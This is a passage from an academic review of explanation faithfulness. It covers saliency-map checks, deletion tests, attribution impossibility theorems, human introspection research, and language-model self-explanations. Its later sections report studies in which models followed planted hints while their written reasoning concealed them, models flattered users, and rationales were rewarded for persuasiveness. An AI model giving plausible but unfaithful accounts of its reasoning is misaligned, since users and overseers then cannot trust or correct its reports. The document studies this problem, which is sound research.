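Critics of the checks agree that an explanation should depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so trained and untrained networks may both respond to it, and correct maps for both would then highlight it. They designed tasks in which correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. The evidence is mainly example maps, but the researchers knew in advance what a correct map should highlight.

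Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that noisy maps score well. The check rewards maps that look different before and after the model's weights are scrambled, and two maps of random speckle always look different. Binder and colleagues prove this for a standard measure of image similarity. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they pass.

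The other objection is that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in the background, no top layer, trained or random, can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after scrambling. In some networks, connections also carry signals around a scrambled layer, so the network's outputs stay similar. When Binder and colleagues ranked methods by covering up parts of images instead, Guided BackProp did much better than the plain gradient, which had passed the scrambling test.

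These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are a weaker defence of Guided BackProp, whose maps stayed the same even after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled every layer. Yona and Greenfeld offer the better defence, that an untrained network can pick out a lone object, but it applies only to images of that kind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for a given task. If Binder and colleagues are right about partial scrambling, calling it necessary is a slight overstatement.

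Researchers have since modified the check and continue to use it. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that averages out noise and another that avoids biased similarity scores. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the original idea to a model that identifies crop diseases, using 40 photographs of apple leaves. After the researchers scrambled the final classifier, the Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, the correlation was 0.75, and it rose to 0.81 when they also scrambled another block of layers. SmoothGrad had been better at pointing to the diseased spots, so a farmer would probably prefer its maps, even though they depended less on what the classifier had learned.

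*Playing the network backward* (2026) found a related problem with LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP. On two image networks, the local edge patterns in their maps kept a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals even when every weight was random. The ranking of the pixels changed, but the maps still looked alike because both methods score patches whose outlines come from the image, not the model.

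Results also vary between networks. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), scrambling changed the maps of a 101-layer network more than those of an 18-layer one for every method except Grad-CAM. A method that passes on one network may need testing again on the next, in line with Jacovi and Goldberg's call to measure faithfulness by degree.

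### Deleting and masking parts of the input

The main alternative leaves the model unchanged and alters the input. A tester removes the highest-scoring pixels or words first and watches the output, which should change quickly if the scores are right. The tester can also start from a blurred image and restore the highest-scoring pixels first. For text, researchers often report comprehensiveness, which is how much the output changes without the high-scoring words, and sufficiency, which is how well those words alone preserve the output.

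These tests check intervention agreement directly, and they caught the problem in the postcode example at once. They are less decisive with real images and text, because removing something means putting something else in its place. Suppose a network is 90% confident that a photograph shows a dog, and its confidence falls to 40% when a grey square covers the dog's face. The face may have mattered, but the square itself may also have disturbed the output, since the network may never have trained on photographs with grey squares. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs treat validity as a separate condition for faithfulness, meaning that the model must have trained on inputs like the altered ones. Blurring the face may be less disruptive than covering it with a grey square, but then the result depends on the tester's choice of replacement.

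The "remove and retrain" measure deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on data without the high-scoring features. The new model can use whatever correlates with the missing features, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the original model relied on them. If someone removed the postcodes from the lender's data and trained a new model on the same 1,000 decisions, it could use income and still get 95% of them right. The small drop would suggest that postcodes hardly mattered, even though the original model used nothing else. Retraining also requires access to the model, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* notes that people often use post-hoc explanations where they have no such access.

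Deletion also works badly when parts of the input can substitute for one another. If a film review contains both "terrible" and "awful", deleting either word alone may leave the prediction negative, so a tester who deletes one word at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Deleting words in groups helps, but a 100-word review has 4,950 pairs of words and many more groups of three or more.

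Language models add a further difficulty because they may answer from what they learned in training rather than from the input text. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that a model may still predict a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses one. They suggest that an explanation citing those words was therefore unfaithful. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because the model may have used the words when they were present and guessed only when they were missing. The same difficulties affect tests of self-explanations.

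Binder and colleagues observe that covering parts of an image and scrambling a model's weights both make the situation less and less like the one that needs explaining. It isn't surprising that these tests sometimes rank explanation methods differently, and the disagreement alone does not show which test is wrong.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes one solution, which is to train language models on partly masked text so that masked inputs resemble their training data. Researchers can then measure faithfulness by masking, and can search for the explanation that scores best. The drawback is that someone must train the model for this purpose, so this doesn't help people who have to explain a model that already exists. The paper also describes research on importance scores as alternating between new methods and papers debunking them.

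### Explanatory inversion

In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether attribution methods sometimes work backwards from the output, which they call explanatory inversion. An inverted explanation gives a feature a high score because it accompanies the output, as low income accompanied denial, even if the feature didn't influence the output.

To test whether explanations were faithful, researchers trained models and then added a misleading clue to the test data. Some models classified small images as circles or squares, and in the test images every square had a bright pixel in the top left corner. Others labelled sentences as positive if they contained "apple" or "banana", and the researchers inserted "peach" into 95% of the positive test sentences. The models had no chance to learn from these clues, so a faithful explanation should ignore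 them.

The researchers combined two quantities into an inversion score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

IS = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

F is the average change in output from removing each feature, weighted by the feature's attribution. R is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output. When the researchers added the clue, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.42 for SHAP on a small neural network with tabular data, from 0.46 to 0.63 for SHAP on the image classifier, and only from 0.580 to 0.585 for LIME on text. The tabular data had known correct answers, and the similarity between SHAP's attributions and those answers fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

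The inversion score is questionable because it can be high for an accurate explanation. In a linear model where a feature has a weight of 2, raising the feature by 1 raises both the output and an accurate attribution (weight times value) by 2. The correlation is perfect, so R is 1 and the inversion score is at least 0.71. The paper also defines R inconsistently, since it describes a high R as a sign of less inversion while the formula counts it as more.

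F has a different problem, because it cannot exceed the largest change in output caused by removing any one feature. If no removal shifts a probability by more than 0.3, F is at most 0.3 and the inversion score is at least about 0.5, however good the explanation is. Tan and colleagues conclude from their non-zero scores that all the methods they tested suffer from inversion, but a faithful method would often get a non-zero score too.

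The comparison before and after adding the clue is more informative, but it still assumes that the clue doesn't change the model's outputs. A network that never saw a bright corner pixel in training might react to one, and then a high score for the pixel would be correct. Adding the pixel to an image and comparing the outputs would show whether the network reacts.

Tan and colleagues also propose a remedy, which shrinks the score of any feature whose attribution fluctuates under small changes to the input. By their own measure, most of the problem remains. The remedy reduced the rise in inversion by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and it made the rise larger in a few cases, such as LIME on a random forest.

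### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree with each other, which makes their imperfections more worrying. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

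Nearly all of them thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these habits into measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two explanations share three of their top five features, the agreement is 60%. The researchers then compared six methods on eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed across different kinds of models and data.

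Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. The two versions of SHAP gave the postcode applicant's income 22.5 points and 0 points, and both calculations were correct. The first measures what income reveals about the likely decision, and the second measures what the model does with income. If a loan officer reads both scores as answers to "did income count against this person?", at least one answer must be wrong, and the scores do not show which.

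Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the methods can share a flaw. Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM, for example, would both highlight the outline of a bird whatever the network had learned. Researchers have also shown that a developer can deliberately make a discriminatory model look harmless in its attributions.

Even a perfectly faithful method could give conflicting explanations if the lender replaced its model. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs point out that two equally accurate models can rely on different features and so produce contradictory attributions for the same applicant.

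### The impossibility theorems

The tests so far don't show whether a better method might solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the scores are not a reliable way to answer some common questions.

The methods in this family have two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, a set of reference inputs:

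Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model. Both properties sound desirable, and people often cite them as reasons to trust SHAP.

The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores for one input and wants to know how the model behaves near that input, for instance whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously over a range around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class, including functions made of straight segments joined together. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

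Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Someone who guesses "falls" with probability p and "rises" otherwise is right with probability p when the output falls and 1 − p when it rises, and these add up to 1. For any rule based on the scores, there are models for which this sum is no higher than 1.

For example, two models give an applicant a credit score based only on income, and the baseline is an income of £20,000.

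| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| £25,000 | 50 | 70 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| £31,000 | 62 | 58 |
| Attribution to income | 20 | 20 |

Completeness requires both attributions to be 60 − 40 = 20, but earning another £1,000 would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. The attribution depends on the scores at the two endpoints, whereas the effect of a small raise depends on the slope at one of them. A plain gradient would distinguish the models, at +2 and −2 points per £1,000, but it would be a poor guide to larger changes.

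Scores of zero can also be misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. But a feature also gets a score of zero if the model's output rises and then returns to its baseline level, however sharply the output is changing at that point.

The theorems are about the worst case, and they have exceptions. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. A user who knows, for example, that the model's output never falls as income rises may also be able to rule out cases like model B. But Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the methods go wrong with significant probability across a range of simple polynomial models, and found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

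SHAP divides up the difference between this prediction and the average one, and income does account for all 20 points in both models. A defender could reply that SHAP was never meant to answer the applicant's question. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not help applicants who take "income: +20" to mean that more income would raise their score. Bilodeau and colleagues describe that reading as a standard belief in the research literature.

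They suggest deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the postcode example, the lender could rerun the 500 denied applications with higher incomes and see 500 denials, then rerun them with unflagged postcodes and see 500 approvals. This would show that the denials depended on postcode rather than income, which a 95% match had hidden. It would not distinguish the model with a stored list from the one that looks up average incomes. Only someone who can run the lender's model can try this method.

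## Explanations in words from people and language models

A borrower who cannot rerun a lender's model can still ask for a reason in words. Lipton's examples of misleading explanations were verbal. A hiring committee talked of leadership, and a game-playing system imitated human commentary. Software computes a Shapley value from a model's outputs by a fixed formula, but no formula links a verbal explanation to the process it describes. Psychologists began testing the reasons people give for their own behaviour decades before language models could give any, and researchers now test language models in much the same way.

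### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one study they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

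In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some of the pairs were meant to make particular answers more likely. For instance, "ocean–moon" was meant to prompt "Tide" when students were asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

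People also reported influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise did not detectably change their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain themselves by judging which causes are plausible, rather than by remembering what happened in their minds. These judgments rely on theories about causes that they share with others in their culture. For example, the weave of a stocking seems a sensible reason for liking it, unlike its place on the table. On this account, people's explanations will be right whenever the real cause is also a plausible one.

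Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Participants read an application from a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether she was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. A separate group, the observers, guessed how such facts would affect such ratings without seeing the application.

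| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were right about intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, but so were the observers, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. This test works equally well for machines.

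The evidence has weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson admit several of them. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look foolish. In the word-pair study, about half of the students who gave a target answer would presumably have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may have been the right reason for some of them. The correlations in the table cover only five facts and compare group averages, which could hide individuals who knew what had swayed them. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that participants had some access to their reasons.

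More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. A shopper might correctly report comparing the weave of the stockings but be unable to sense why the comparison favoured the pair on the right. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it is less help to a rejected job applicant who wants to know what made the difference.

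### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows an influence across a group, but it cannot show that any one shopper's reason was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show that an individual's reason was false. They asked 120 participants to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

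Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The figure was no higher than 27% even when the faces were dissimilar and participants had unlimited time to choose. The detection rate for all swaps rises to at most 26% if it includes people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons participants gave for swapped and unswapped choices.

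Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, so those features cannot have been reasons for the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". The reasons that fitted only the wrong face are unusually direct evidence that a person can sincerely give a plausible but false explanation.

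Whether they were sincere is now in dispute. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with 64 participants and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not participants reported them. Participants also failed to report some swaps they had noticed. The study concludes that people often detect a swap and keep quiet, perhaps from reluctance to challenge the experimenter. A widened pupil does not prove conscious awareness, and in the first experiment only 11 participants had pupil data for swaps they did not report. But if the conclusion is right, many participants knew what they had chosen and made up reasons out of politeness, though their explanations would still be plausible and unfaithful.

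The way people are asked about a choice also affects what they report. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick with an expert who guided some participants through a description of their choice. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. This suggests that people can often recover more about a choice than they offer when simply asked why they made it.

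The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of choices between films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

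Morris and colleagues also ran the observer test. They showed new participants all of another person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the averages for the people who made the choices. This gap is evidence of introspection by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard.

The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every attribute was visible and labelled. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that nobody would think to mention. People seem to know a good deal about how they weigh the considerations in front of them, and much less about influences that don't look like considerations. Even in Morris and colleagues' more favourable setting, accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse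 than chance, and people's ratings of their own self-insight did not predict their accuracy.

### The double-standard argument

If people's stated reasons are often unreliable, it may seem unfair to reject a machine's explanations for being unreliable. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human ones are. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression, and a well-dressed applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one. People are also good at inventing reasons afterwards. When judges and officials give reasons, they justify their decisions without describing what went on in their brains.

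Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation but object to rules that demand an account of a system's internal workings. They prefer explanations that resemble the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which accounts for behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and goals. People already explain their own actions this way, usually in a few sentences about the one factor that seemed decisive.

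In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the reasoning into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent. The evidence on people only partly supports the first premise, since Morris's participants could report their weights quite well. The second premise is weaker still, because two equally opaque decision-makers can both be too opaque. If a committee's talk of leadership hides racial discrimination, that is a reason to examine committees more closely. Lipton used the committee as a warning, so he was applying the same standard to people and AI systems.

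There are also good reasons to hold machines to a higher standard than people in some respects. Anyone with access to the postcode lender's model could rerun 500 applications with different incomes, which nobody can do with a loan officer, so the higher standard is easier to meet. People's right to privacy limits how far others may probe their minds, but a credit model has no such right. A model can also go wrong because of a technical detail unrelated to goals or beliefs. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", and an account of its "beliefs" about atheism would have hidden the fault.

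Zerilli and colleagues are right that a useful explanation can leave out almost all of the computation. But as they write, "utility and truth are not the same things". A one-sentence, non-technical reason for refusing a loan can still be wrong about what made the difference.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) draws a different lesson from human experts. Experts often reconstruct their reasoning after reaching a judgement, and studies have found that what they attend to can differ from what they report. People still trust them because their judgements have a good track record. Oh suggests that post-hoc explanations in science can earn trust in the same way, through testing, even if they are only approximate.

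The comparison works only if the record covers how reliable past explanations were. A doctor's history of correct diagnoses is a reason to believe the next diagnosis, but not the doctor's account of how they reached it. Oh recognises part of this problem and assumes that the explanation methods in question capture the model's behaviour clearly better than chance. He also leaves generative models out of his argument, so extending it to a chatbot's stated reasons would require evidence that those reasons are reliable.

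### How training could reward plausible reasons

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The text includes many explanations that people wrote for their own answers, so the model learns which reasons usually accompany which conclusions. Nisbett and Wilson thought people used a similar stock of common theories to explain their own behavior. The model's learned associations can supply a sensible reason for almost any answer, but they don't record how the model reached that answer.

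People then compare the model's replies, and developers adjust its parameters to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. These raters see the words but not the computation, so they cannot directly reward faithfulness. Suppose a model picks answer B because the user hinted at it. "I chose B because you suggested it" would be faithful, but a rater may well prefer a paragraph of evidence for B. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models tend to agree with users and flatter them.

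Some researchers have optimised explanations directly for persuasion. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method called MARIO, which rewards a model for writing rationales that lead a separate judge to the correct answer. A rationale can earn the full reward even if the model made no use of it. This is a clear example of the optimisation for acceptance that worried Lipton, although the judge is another model.

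It is harder to show that approval training makes explanations less faithful. The best test would compare the same model before and after the training. Cheah and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback improved faithfulness in some settings, so such training does not always have the effect Lipton feared.

There is clearer evidence that a prompt can make a model's explanations look more human but describe the model less well. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* asked ten models to edit a text just enough to reverse their own decision about it. When the models first had to name the key evidence for their decision, their edits changed less of the text and fell more often on passages that people had marked as important, but were less successful at reversing the decision.

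Plausibility and faithfulness were negatively correlated when the researchers compared this prompt with the others, but both rose with model size. Larger models were better at reversing their own decisions, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and their edits also matched the human markings more closely.

### Reasoning before an answer and explanation after it

Chain-of-thought reasoning comes before the answer, so it can influence the answer as well as explain it. Cheah and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. Causal faithfulness is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers test it by deleting part of the reasoning or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. Explanatory faithfulness is whether the text reflects what influenced the decision, and researchers test it by changing the question.

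A model can meet either standard without the other. A user's hint at B may lead the model to write a one-sided argument for B that never mentions the hint, and then to answer B because of that argument. If the model instead answered B at once and then wrote "because you suggested it", the explanation would be accurate but would not have affected the answer.

Asking a language model to explain a prediction can also change the prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models' accuracy changes when a prompt asks them to explain their predictions. A model may therefore give reasons for a prediction it would not have made without being asked to explain it.

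### Planted cues

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an experiment on language models that was roughly like Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after worked examples whose options they had reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A) to new questions, and this and similar cues lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and this reasoning often supported the wrong answer. The researchers reviewed 426 such explanations, and only one mentioned the cue.

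Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two such models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint led the model to change its answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. These rates are much higher than one in 426, though the cues and questions differed. All four models are now several generations old.

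Cheah and colleagues point out that tests of this kind count only the cases in which the cue made a difference, so a model that mentioned every cue, important or not, would get a perfect score. They use a measure that also counts the cases in which the cue made no difference.

In one of their examples, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model asked for the motive might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and ask again. The explanation should mention the secrecy if the answer changes, for example to "to take credit", but not if the answer stays the same. The score is the correlation, across cases, between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

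Suppose a model has the following results on 100 questions.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| The word made no difference | 10 | 40 |

The score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / (50 × 50) = 0.6. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned the word in exactly the cases where it mattered. A model that always or never mentioned the word would score 0.

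Before any special training, the two models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, scored close to zero, so a reader could have learned almost nothing from their explanations about whether the inserted word had mattered. Both models are small, with about eight billion parameters each. Larger models are better at finding edits that reverse their own decisions, so the largest current models may well do better on this test too.

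In tests with planted cues, a changed answer may be due to chance, because a language model's answers vary between runs. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by using a setting that removes the randomness. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that artificial inputs may contain patterns that models can exploit, which would make an explanation look more faithful in the test than it is in ordinary use.

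### An addition sum

Planted cues show whether an explanation mentions what influenced an answer, but reveal little about how the model computed the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* examined this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The researchers found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

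Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing sums. This fits the account of training above and closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

How bad the explanation is depends on what someone wants from it. The school method is correct, so the explanation has output agreement on every sum the model gets right, but it lacks internal agreement. A teacher checking the answer might not care, but an engineer trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong would look for missed carries, when the fault might lie in the rough estimate. The evidence is also limited, because Anthropic traced the calculation with tools that capture only part of what the model does.

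### What language models can report about themselves

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations reflect real introspection. They argue that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. This goes too far as a claim about what is possible, because a model writing an explanation can usually draw on intermediate results from its processing of the question, which remain available for the rest of the conversation. Researchers have to test whether the model uses them.

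Cheah and colleagues trained their two models to predict whether an inserted word would change their own answer. The correlation between the predictions and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the same models were asked to explain their answers, their explanations still mostly omitted the words that had mattered. Similarly, people in the pupil study noticed more swaps than they reported.

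Good predictions alone do not establish introspection. A model might learn general rules about which words tend to change answers, for example that "secretly" makes a motive look worse, and an outsider could learn the same rules. Nisbett and Wilson's observer test can check for this. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models on the same records of that behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did, though only on fairly simple tasks.

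In a more direct test in 2025, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into Claude models while they were running and asked whether they detected anything unusual. The best of them identified the concept about 20% of the time. That is far too unreliable for explaining a medical diagnosis, but it suggests that language models have at least some access to their own processing.

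### Training for faithful explanations

If approval training can reward plausibility, another kind of training might reward faithfulness. Cheah and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an inserted word that had changed its answer, or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise. The researchers could not prepare the correct labels in advance, because a word that sways one model may have no effect on another, or on the same model later in training. They had to measure each word's influence again as training went on.

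The score rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. In a balanced table like the one above, this would mean mention and influence matched in about 83 of 100 cases. The score reached 0.691 on StrategyQA, whose questions the researchers had kept out of training. They also checked for two obvious ways of cheating, copying large parts of the question into the explanation and keeping explanations short to avoid mentioning the wrong thing, and concluded that neither accounted for the improvement.

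The researchers used two kinds of influence, either random words or a phrase that revealed the user's opinion, and the skill transferred poorly from one to the other. Llama models trained on random words became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but training on opinions did not help them disclose the influence of random words. Qwen models showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the difference.

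These results suggest that explanations in words need not be unfaithful. They also support Lipton's view that the outcome depends on what developers optimise for. But the training rewards models for disclosing influences that researchers thought to insert. A bank that trained its model to disclose inserted words would have little reason to assume that the model would also disclose the influence of an applicant's postcode.

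### What an omitted cue proves

An explanation can leave out a cue that changed the answer and still give reasons that contributed to it. Nisbett and Wilson made the same point about their own experiments, noting that a planted cue may have been necessary for a response without being sufficient, and that people may have been right that something else mattered more.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient's notes to a language model and adds, "I suspect B." The model answers B and cites the patient's fever. The table compares two models that might have produced this reply.

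| Doctor's suggestion | Fever in the notes | First model's answer | Second model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | B | B |
| No | Yes | A | A |
| Yes | No | A | B |

The first model needed both the suggestion and the fever to answer B, so its explanation is true but incomplete. The second model would have answered B without the fever, so the fever it gave as its reason made no difference to its answer. A planted-cue experiment compares only the first two rows, where the models behave identically. To tell the models apart, someone also has to remove the fever from the notes.

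Both explanations leave out the fact that either model would have answered A if the doctor had not mentioned B first. Without knowing this, the doctor may take B as a second opinion.

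## Feeling that one understands and actually understanding

A doctor who asks a language model about a patient may feel that they know why it answered B, because the model cited a fever and a fever fits B. But the doctor may still be unable to predict what the model would answer for a patient without a fever. The doctor's feeling is a sense of understanding, while demonstrated understanding is the ability to predict a model's outputs or name what drives them. Critics who speak of false understanding usually mean that people have the feeling without the ability. But someone can also have both by luck, so the criticism needs a third notion, warranted understanding, which depends on why the person is confident.

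### Trout's case against the feeling

The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to truth, even in science. People tend to accept an explanation when it "feels right", but Trout thinks this feeling is only a kind of confidence that someone has answered the question. Alchemists surely had it, and so did Galen when he blamed melancholy on black bile. Darwin also found natural selection satisfying, so the feeling sometimes accompanies a true explanation.

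Trout traces much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, one of which is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. When the same people were asked three to six months later to recall their estimates, 84% showed hindsight bias, for instance by recalling a higher estimate for an event than they had given. Explanations also usually come after the outcome. A borrower who reads why a lender refused a loan already knows about the refusal, and may conclude that it was predictable all along.

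The other bias is overconfidence. In a study of beliefs about common causes of death, people who put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, compared with the 99% those odds imply. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Trout suggests that this confidence does harm because people who feel that they understand stop looking for other explanations.

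People can also learn without feeling that they understand. In experiments Trout describes, listeners heard words from a group of speakers over several days. They later identified words faster and more accurately in those speakers' voices, although they were unaware of having learned anything about the voices. Trout counts this as a form of understanding and concludes that an explanation is good because it is accurate, regardless of how it feels.

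The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Trout's. Trout denies that the feeling is even positively correlated with accuracy, but in the study of causes of death, the most confident people were also right most often, even though they were far too confident.

### Replies to Trout

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations, and that other researchers have questioned the methods behind the general finding of overconfidence. Ylikoski accepts that the feeling is highly fallible but thinks it helps people by giving them the confidence to try things, rewarding curiosity and signaling when they know enough to act. Nobody has time to understand everything fully, so even an unreliable signal to stop inquiring can be useful.

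This defence is less convincing for post-hoc explanations. If developers select explanations for acceptance, they are selecting the ones that set off the signal.

Henk de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, took Trout to be dismissing understanding itself as irrelevant to knowledge, or even dangerous, and defended a pragmatic notion of understanding. In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout called this a fundamental misinterpretation. The 2002 paper supports him, since it attacks the feeling of understanding but describes understanding itself as "a cluster of epistemic virtues". *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that both nevertheless identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

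### The illusion of explanatory depth

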